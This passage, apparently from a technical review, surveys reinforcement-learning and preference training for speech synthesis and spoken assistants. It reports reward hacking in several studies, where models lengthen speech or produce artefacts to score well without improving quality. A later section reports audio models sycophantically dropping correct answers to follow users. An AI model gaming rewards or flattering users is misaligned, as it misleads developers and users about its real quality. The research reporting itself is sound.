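A few bad recordings could produce that figure even if the model read most of the text correctly, because extra characters count as errors and a single recording can score well over 100%. For example, if one reading in ten ran on and scored 400%, and the rest scored 3%, the average would be about 43%. Listeners still preferred this version to the flat one, by 125 points.

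Speaker similarity doesn't penalise a model for failing to stop, because a voice that runs on after the last word still sounds like the same person. The error rate should have discouraged the extra speech, though, because with both $\tau$ settings at 3, a reading with 43% errors would lose about three quarters of its reward. The gap in the similarity measure is therefore only part of the explanation, and unstable training is probably another.

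A later system, Audio8-TTS, used both rewards without this failure. Its GRPO stage, described in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), put 70% of the weight on recognition accuracy and 30% on similarity. The model's average error rate across nine languages fell from 5.41% to 5.01%. In a blind listening test, people rated the voice about as natural after this stage as before it.

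A Japanese study shows that speech can become too long even without a similarity reward. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a team at SB Intuitions in Tokyo wanted to correct pronunciation errors that an ordinary speech recogniser can miss. Most kanji, the Japanese characters borrowed from Chinese, have several readings. The character for "person" is *hito* on its own but *jin* in *nihonjin*, "Japanese person". If a synthetic voice uses the wrong reading, a recogniser may still transcribe the intended word correctly, so the voice loses no reward.

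Zhu and colleagues therefore used a recogniser that outputs kana, the Japanese phonetic script, and compared its transcript with the correct pronunciation. The table shows the error rate on the kanji being tested, measured first by this recogniser and then by an independent one not used in training.

| Version | Reading errors, reward's recogniser | Reading errors, independent recogniser |
|---|---|---|
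| Before reinforcement learning | 10.77% | 16.69% |
| Ordinary recogniser reward | 9.65% | 14.78% |
| Kana reward | 7.17% | 11.52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on targeted examples | 7.61% | 13.77% |

The kana reward produced about 26% fewer reading errors than the ordinary reward, or 22% fewer when measured with the independent recogniser. It also reached its best result after 4,000 steps, compared with 18,000 for the ordinary reward. Ordinary character error rates were almost identical, at 4.15% and 4.10%, so they would not have shown the improvement.

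Without a KL penalty, the kana reward more than doubled the average length of the output within a few thousand steps, while the ordinary reward changed it only moderately. Slow speech is probably easier to transcribe sound by sound, and neither reward penalises length. A KL penalty discourages stretched speech because the model was unlikely to produce it before training. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the average length stayed within about 2% of the original.

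Zhu and colleagues ran no listening test, and even a perfect kana transcript doesn't show pitch. In standard Japanese, *hashi* can mean "chopsticks" or "bridge" depending on its pitch, but both are written with the same kana. A model could therefore earn the full reward while getting the pitch wrong.

Limits on drift matter for other rewards too. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained a system that builds speech by gradually removing noise. Despite the title, the reward came from UTMOS, the automatic quality predictor. One method with no limit on drift lowered the UTMOS score from 2.90 to 2.69, even though the training was meant to raise it. The best method, which included the model's original training loss as a penalty, raised the score to 3.65, and people preferred its speech to the original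 model's 67% of the time.

### Rewards for pauses, pitch and emphasis

Developers can also add reward terms for qualities the recogniser doesn't measure. In the Alibaba study, Gao and colleagues penalised readings whose length differed from the median of their group, which stopped the speech from slowing down and reduced errors slightly. They then rewarded varied tokens and pitch. English word errors rose from 5.28% to 5.58%, but they report, without giving scores, that this version did best in subjective evaluation.

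A reward for pitch variation also has a flaw, because it scores a lurch in pitch on the wrong word as highly as stress on the right one. Emotion rewards have similar weaknesses. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a model could score well on a simple emotion reward by producing acoustic artefacts, even as the speech sounded worse.

*EmphTTS* (Li, Silas and colleagues, 2026) cites the Korean result as a reason to reward emphasis on particular words. Its GRPO reward combined accuracy, speaker similarity and a software check that the stress fell on the marked words. The score for correct emphasis rose from 0.67 to 0.75 out of 1, and listeners preferred the new emphasis in 44% of comparisons and the old in 30%. But GRPO changed only the predicted length of each recording and left the network that produces the speech fixed, so the result doesn't show whether an emphasis reward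 would have kept Channel's model from going flat.

Audio8-TTS has a more general remedy that starts from human judgements. Listeners compared six open systems reading the same sentences in the same cloned voices, so they could not just vote for the voice they liked best. Cai and colleagues put real recordings at the top of the resulting ranking and trained a "realism critic" to reproduce it. The critic compares each synthetic reading with a person's recording of the same sentence. Although trained on only four of the systems, it scored the other two in line with the listeners' ranking.

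The researchers also shortened the pauses in synthetic recordings and trained the critic to score these versions lower. A model could then keep its pauses and its score by making the whole reading longer, so they penalised readings more than 35% longer than the human recording.

In the blind listening test, the version trained with the critic scored substantially higher than the two earlier ones. Its average error rate also fell, from 5.01% to 4.86%, so better prosody need not reduce accuracy. These results support Shin and colleagues' main argument better than their DPO rounds do, because a reward based on listeners' judgements clearly improved a voice that recogniser and similarity rewards had not improved.

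### Expert speech as the target

Another way to teach prosody is to use a real recording, or the output of a stronger system, as the preferred half of each pair. Developers then need no listeners to compare the two, because they assume that this speech is better than the model's own attempt. In October 2026, Vu, Zhao and Wang tested this assumption in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* and found that it often fails.

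They trained the first CosyVoice model, with 300 million parameters, to prefer audiobook recordings to its own readings. They tried the DPO, WPO, APO-zero and NCA losses. WPO, which gives DPO's pairs different weights, had much the same trouble as DPO. Its error rate on an audiobook test was 4.81% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 25.57% at $\beta = 0.01$. For DPO, APO-zero and NCA, the table shows word error rates on two tests and the share of a fixed set of expert recordings that became more probable under the trained model.

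| Training | $\beta$ | Errors, audiobook test | Errors, second test | Expert recordings made more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.87% | 4.27% | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | 0% |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | 0% |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | 99.8% |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | 97.7% |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | 3.74% | 96.0% |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | 3.39% | 97.6% |

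DPO made the expert recordings less probable, which seems to be the opposite of its purpose. This can happen because its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two readings in a pair. If training lowers the log-probability of the expert recording by 10 and that of the model's own reading by 30, the gap grows by 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is a difference of 2 in implied reward, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Both readings become less likely, and the lost probability goes to other sequences of speech tokens that nobody has judged, some of which may be garbled.

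With $\beta = 0.1$, each token of the expert recordings became about 29% less probable on average, and each token of the model's own readings about 76% less. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 weakens the restraint, because the log probabilities have to move ten times as far to produce the same implied reward. At that setting, the tokens of the expert recordings became 97% less probable.

APO-zero scores the two halves separately:

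$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_l)\big)$$

Making the expert recording less probable always raises this loss, whatever happens to the other reading. NCA also rewards raising its probability, but only up to a point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum is 1,024 times the recording's probability before training, a modest change when spread over hundreds of tokens.

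### Why better examples need not make a better student

The damage depended on the choice of expert speech as well as the loss function, so falling probabilities don't fully explain it. When Vu and colleagues replaced the audiobook recordings with speech from Qwen3-TTS, DPO again made the expert speech less probable, but errors fell to 3.27% on the audiobook test and 2.60% on the other.

One difference between the real recordings and the Qwen3-TTS speech is how well they survive conversion into the model's own speech tokens, since the model can learn only from what survives. After conversion to tokens and back, the real recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility, while the Qwen3-TTS speech kept nearly all of its advantage. Its error rate rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%, still below CosyVoice's 4.2%.

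The Qwen3-TTS speech was also closer to what CosyVoice already tended to produce. Before training, CosyVoice gave each token of the Qwen3-TTS speech a typical probability of about 10%, compared with 8% for its own readings and 6.5% for the audiobook recordings. Training may move a model towards examples it already rates as likely, whereas unlikely examples may mainly push it away from its usual output. The study did not isolate this effect.

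The researchers tried to narrow the distance by keeping the first part of each expert recording and having the model finish it, before moving on to complete recordings. With audiobook recordings, this reduced DPO's errors from 4.59% to 4.26%, still worse than no training. With Qwen3-TTS speech, it raised them from 3.27% to 4.27%. A second model, GPT-SoVITS, did worse with ordinary DPO on the audiobook recordings, with errors rising from 9.50% to 18.12%.

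Using the model's own speech for both halves of each pair avoids the problem of distance but doesn't guarantee stability. The Korean team built its pairs this way, and the first round still doubled the character error rate.

Vu and colleagues used only automatic measures, so they can't tell whether the model trained on audiobook recordings sounded more natural at an error rate of 4.59%. Their quality predictor gave the human recordings 4.15 out of 5 and the untrained CosyVoice 4.48, so it is a poor measure of how human a voice sounds. At an error rate of 29.78%, no gain in prosody could make up for the lost words.

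Expert speech can instead help train the reward model. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes one that learns to prefer expert recordings to synthetic ones by their prosody, along with a separate pronunciation reward meant to discourage the speech model from exploiting the prosody reward. The speech model then trains on its own readings, as Audio8-TTS does with its critic. Cai and colleagues point out that this approach can make a model's existing patterns of prosody more or less common, but can't teach it a pattern it never produces.

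## Chatbots that speak: do preferences for text hold for voice?

A text-to-speech system reads out a script, but a voice assistant also has to choose the words, and developers often use text to train it to choose them. If a separate voice system reads a chatbot's replies aloud, the chatbot keeps the preferences it learned from people who read its answers. For models that take in speech directly, *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes making training data by running written conversations through a text-to-speech system. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, call this the standard way to produce preference data for speech.

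Training chatbots that speak on preferences for text assumes that people prefer the same answer whether they read it or hear it. Broukhim and colleagues found that people's preferences often differ between the two, although noise in the ratings exaggerates the difference.

### The same answers, read and heard

The researchers took 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and 21 language models. Each prompt came with two answers, which were converted to speech using a voice system called Kokoro. The study used ratings from 94 people in the United States, about half of whom read the answers while the others listened. Both groups rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then picked a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to hear each answer in full at least once.

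Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer in 53 of the 100 cases, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement is noise. Each average came from only eight to ten ratings, so even two groups of readers would sometimes favour different answers. The averages had a reliability of 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, where 1 means no noise. If listening made no difference, and these figures also applied to the gap between two answers, the groups would have agreed only about 78% of the time. The gap between two similar answers may be harder to measure than the quality of one, which would make the expected agreement even lower.

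A statistical model of the individual ratings, which allows for differences between raters, gives better evidence that listening matters. The effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain. Listening typically moved the gap between two answers by about 13 points in either direction.

The two groups disagreed most on the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation. They favoured different answers for 68% of those prompts, compared with 35% of the others. Both groups read the earlier conversation on screen, so listeners had to connect a spoken answer to a written context, which may have made its relevance harder to judge.

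Both readers and listeners gave longer answers higher ratings, but length had a roughly 40% larger effect on readers, perhaps because listeners can't see at a glance that one answer is longer. This difference only just reached statistical significance, and it did not hold for every voice when Broukhim and colleagues repeated the test on 30 of the prompts with three other voices and 48 new raters. The table shows the average gap between two ratings when a rater preferred one answer, and the estimated effect of length on ratings.

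| How people received the answers | Gap between ratings | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| As text | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Kokoro, original voice | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Kokoro, male voice | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Chatterbox, the most expressive voice | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-TTS, female voice | 26.1 | 3.0 |

Answer length mattered more to people listening to Chatterbox than to readers. Each of the new voices had only 15 to 17 raters, so the individual estimates are rough, but a developer can't assume that having listeners rate answers will remove a bias towards long ones.

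The narrower gaps between listeners' ratings matter if a developer turns ratings into preference pairs and drops the pairs with close scores. In the main study, dropping pairs rated less than 20 points apart would discard about half of the listeners' preferences but a smaller share of the readers'.

In another follow-up, listeners also heard the earlier conversation. When the user and the assistant had different voices, the gap between ratings widened almost to the readers' level. When one voice read both parts, the gap stayed narrow, but 10 of the 22 raters in that group gave nearly the same rating to everything. This reduced the group's agreement almost to zero and could by itself have narrowed the gap. Without the faster half of the group, the gap was 19.6, close to the original listeners' 19.0 on the same prompts.

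The study tested answers that language models wrote to be read on a screen, and answers written for listeners might produce different results. It also left out offensive or distressing content, so it does not show how people judge a spoken refusal.

### How many listeners a pair needs

One person's rating is a poor guide to other people's. The reliability of a single rating, $\rho$, was 0.31 for listeners and 0.24 for readers, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging $k$ ratings raises reliability to

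$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For listeners, three ratings give a reliability of 0.58, which Broukhim and colleagues class as moderate, and nine give 0.80, which they class as good. Trials also took longer with audio, averaging 136 seconds compared with 79 for text.

Nine ratings per answer would be valuable for comparing two finished assistants. For training, it may be better to spend the same money on more pairs, as OpenAI did for its 2020 summariser, because a reward model can average out noise across many examples.

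Developers can also use a model to decide where they need more raters. People agreed with one another more when GPT-4o's ratings of two answers were far apart, and two other models gave similar results. Broukhim and colleagues estimate that using two raters for these clear cases, and three for the rest, would cut the cost of rating the clear cases by about a third.

### Answers written for listening

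Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, studied what makes an answer suitable for speech. They had GPT-4 answer 80 questions, then asked people to rate the answers as text or audio on scales from 0 to 2. Relevance, helpfulness and correctness scored about the same in both forms. The score for length fell from 1.70 as text to 1.44 as audio, and most of the low length scores were for answers that were too long. The score for amount of information fell from 1.72 to 1.59, and listeners found the answers slightly harder to understand than readers did.

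A listener can't skip ahead or look back, and a voice can't read out a bullet point or a bracket. The researchers turned advice from radio journalists into a prompt that asked for simple words and sentences and no lists. If an answer needed many steps, they instructed the model to give the first three to five and ask whether the user was ready for more.

Cho and colleagues also collected SpeechPref, a set of about 20,000 preference pairs. Several language models wrote the answers under different instructions, so the answers varied in length and simplicity. Raters heard both answers in full and never saw the text. The team used the pairs to train two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and Falcon. PPO and DPO worked about equally well. The table gives average answer lengths in words.

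| Version | OLMo | Falcon | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 211 | 45 | 182 |
| Speech prompt | 141 | 40 | 37 |
| Speech prompt with examples | 109 | 48 | 40 |
| DPO | 175 | 41 | – |
| DPO, speech prompt and examples | 96 | 51 | – |

At Kokoro's pace of 158 words a minute, GPT-4's original answers would take 69 seconds and the shortest version 14.

People preferred the versions that combined DPO with the prompt and examples, or saw no real difference, in about three quarters of comparisons with the original models. Much of that improvement came from the prompt. The combined versions led models that had only the prompt and examples by 19 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 pairs of answers, so the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 with a speech prompt beat the best versions of both smaller models, despite having no preference training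 on SpeechPref. For a developer with a capable model, it therefore makes sense to try better instructions before paying listeners to compare answers.

Falcon's best version wrote slightly longer answers than the original, so listeners wanted more than brevity. This helps reconcile the two studies. People may rate a 50-word answer above a 40-word one because it is more complete, and still object to listening for over a minute.

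*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the idea to Japanese. For part of its data, the researchers translated conversation openings, had the model write several replies to each and scored them. They used the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one in each pair, then converted the text to speech. This method is meant to find wording that suits speech, but it no longer depends on listeners' reactions.

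### Learning when to speak

Even a well-worded reply is annoying if it interrupts the user or comes after a long silence. Timing matters most in "full-duplex" models, which listen and speak at the same time. Moshi, an open full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai, processes the user's audio while producing its own audio and a matching stream of text, in 12.5 steps per second. While Moshi is silent, the text stream contains padding tokens. A reply that starts 1.6 seconds later therefore has 20 more steps before its first word, and DPO can train the model to make one starting time more likely than another.

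In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from people's conversations with Moshi. They transcribed the users' speech, discarded the recordings for privacy, and later recreated the users' side with a synthetic voice that kept the original timing.

The researchers used a language model, Mistral Large 2, rather than the users to judge Moshi's replies. It read the transcripts and scored the replies for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It also looked for interruptions and failures to respond, but language models are unreliable at judging timestamps, so the researchers added programmed checks. Despite its title, the study used AI feedback and automatic checks on conversations that people had supplied.

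When a reply was wrong or unsafe, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better one. When Moshi had interrupted, the preferred version began after the user finished speaking and kept the same words if they were suitable. When Moshi had stayed silent, the preferred version was a new reply at the right time. This process produced 154,301 pairs from separate points in the conversations, and 57% of them concerned only timing.

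The table shows how different kinds of pair affected Moshi. Question scores are averages over three spoken-question tests. Safety scores measure how often the model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Reply lengths are approximate word counts.

| Training pairs | Number | Questions | Safety | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% | 70.9% | 20.8 |
| Different wording only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% | 26.5 |
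| Interrupting or waiting | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Staying silent or answering | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% | 88.5 |
| Final mixture | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51.4 |

The pairs that corrected silence improved factual answers more than the pairs that corrected wording. There were more of the silence pairs, and their preferred replies came from a stronger language model, so they could teach content as well as timing. A model that speaks more often also has more chances to answer correctly. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that training against silence can make a model talk far too much, which is why Wu and colleagues used fewer of these pairs in the final mixture.

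In one conversation that shows the change in safety, a user asked how to break into a house. The original Moshi offered tips, much as InstructGPT had with shoplifting, while the trained version declined and asked for a different question.

The published tests do not count interruptions, so they don't show whether Moshi learned to wait its turn. The researchers had people talk to versions of Moshi with and without the feedback training, then had others rate transcripts of the conversations. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version scored higher for coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer ones, it still scored higher for engagement, but the other results were mixed. It is also hard to judge from a transcript whether a reply came too early or sounded natural.

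The same pairs worked less well with another voice. When the researchers trained a version of Moshi that had a slightly different female voice, its safety score rose by 11 points, but its reply length grew from 19 to 91 words. Its pronunciation also got worse, with the word error rate rising from 3.8% to 5.9%.

### Rewards for pauses and interruptions

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) measured timing directly in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*. They used GRPO to train Moshi on short extracts from recorded human conversations, and did the same with PersonaPlex, a model built on Moshi that can also follow a written role and copy a voice.

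Software detected when the model was speaking, and simple rules rewarded it for staying silent while a user hesitated, answering promptly when the user finished or interrupted, and making brief sounds such as "mm-hm" at the points where a person had made them. A language model also scored transcripts of the replies, because rewards for speed alone can make the content worse.

The table shows results after training on Seamless Interaction, a collection of conversations by actors and members of the public.

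| Measure | Moshi | After training | PersonaPlex | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts talking during a user's pause | 52.8% | 46.3% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Takes its turn when the user finishes | 73.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Delay after the user interrupts | 1.38 s | 0.41 s | 0.27 s | 0.22 s |
| Relevance of the reply after that, 0 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.50 | 4.53 |

A model can easily improve on one of the first two measures at the expense of the other, since a model that always speaks will never miss its turn. In a separate test on telephone conversations, Moshi talked through 74% of users' pauses when trained without the examples of pauses, compared with 42% when trained on everything. Training without the examples of turn-taking more than doubled its delay in answering. Improvement on both measures therefore suggests that the models got better at telling a pause from the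 end of a turn, although they still talked through many pauses.

PersonaPlex's score on a safety task fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on the telephone calls, but was almost unchanged at 3.28 after training on Seamless Interaction. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the friendly, cooperative phone calls may have made the model less likely to refuse. The drop is small, and the evaluation was entirely automatic, with one AI system as the conversation partner and another as the judge.

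### Separating the words from the voice

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sets of paired replies to distinguish preferences about content from preferences about delivery. For content, a language model compared replies with different wording. For sound quality, intelligibility and emotion, both replies in a pair had the same words, so only the delivery could explain the preference, and automatic measures chose the winner.

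The researchers built 165,700 pairs of recordings, but no listener chose between them. Training on one set of pairs mainly improved the quality that set targeted, while training on all the sets improved both content and naturalness.

Researchers often use feedback to train only part of a speaking model. Wu and colleagues got better answers from Moshi when they applied DPO to its text stream alone than when they included its audio tokens, and Ohashi and colleagues also trained only the text stream. *WavAlign* (2026) limits preference training to the part of the model that controls meaning and uses other training to improve the sound. Moshi's text stream controls timing as well as words, so training it alone can still change when the model speaks, but it gives little direct control over tone of voice.

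### Commercial assistants and agreement with users

Documents on how the best-known assistants are trained leave the role of listeners unclear. The "human-preference data" used to train Gemini 3 Pro could come from people who read answers, people who heard them or both. OpenAI says it may train on conversations with ChatGPT, but that does not establish that it turns spoken ones into preference data. Alibaba's Qwen team has reported using human feedback only for a text model and a system that reads scripts aloud, which does not show how the company trains an assistant to hold a spoken conversation.

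Models that take in audio can be sycophantic, as text chatbots can. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and an audio version of GPT-4o mini, on 4,319 questions about speech, music and other sounds. In one version of the test, the user expressed doubt or suggested a different answer after the model had answered. In another, the user's request assumed a particular answer.

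The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer and how often it accepted a valid correction. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then abandons 20 of those answers, it scores 25% on the first measure. Both measures are necessary because a model that never changed its answers would score a perfect 0% on the first but would also reject every valid correction.

Requests that took an answer for granted had the largest effect. When users suggested an answer outright, models abandoned correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. In 14 of the 18 reported combinations of model and test, more than 60% of the switches were to the answer the user had suggested, so the models were mostly following the user and not just guessing again. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the problem.

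Yao and colleagues tested whether models rely more on the audio they receive than on what a user tells them. Their results don't show whether feedback training caused the models' agreement with users, or whether spoken replies are more flattering than written ones.

In the ratings Broukhim and colleagues collected, readers' scores closely matched those of the people who had originally held the conversations, but listeners rated the same answers about 7 points higher. Listeners who thought a recording sounded better also tended to rate the answer's content higher, by nearly 8 points for a typical difference in sound quality. Some may have judged the sound more kindly because they liked the answer. But if a pleasant voice makes an answer seem better, a reward model trained on listeners' ratings could wrongly attribute the voice's effect to the words.
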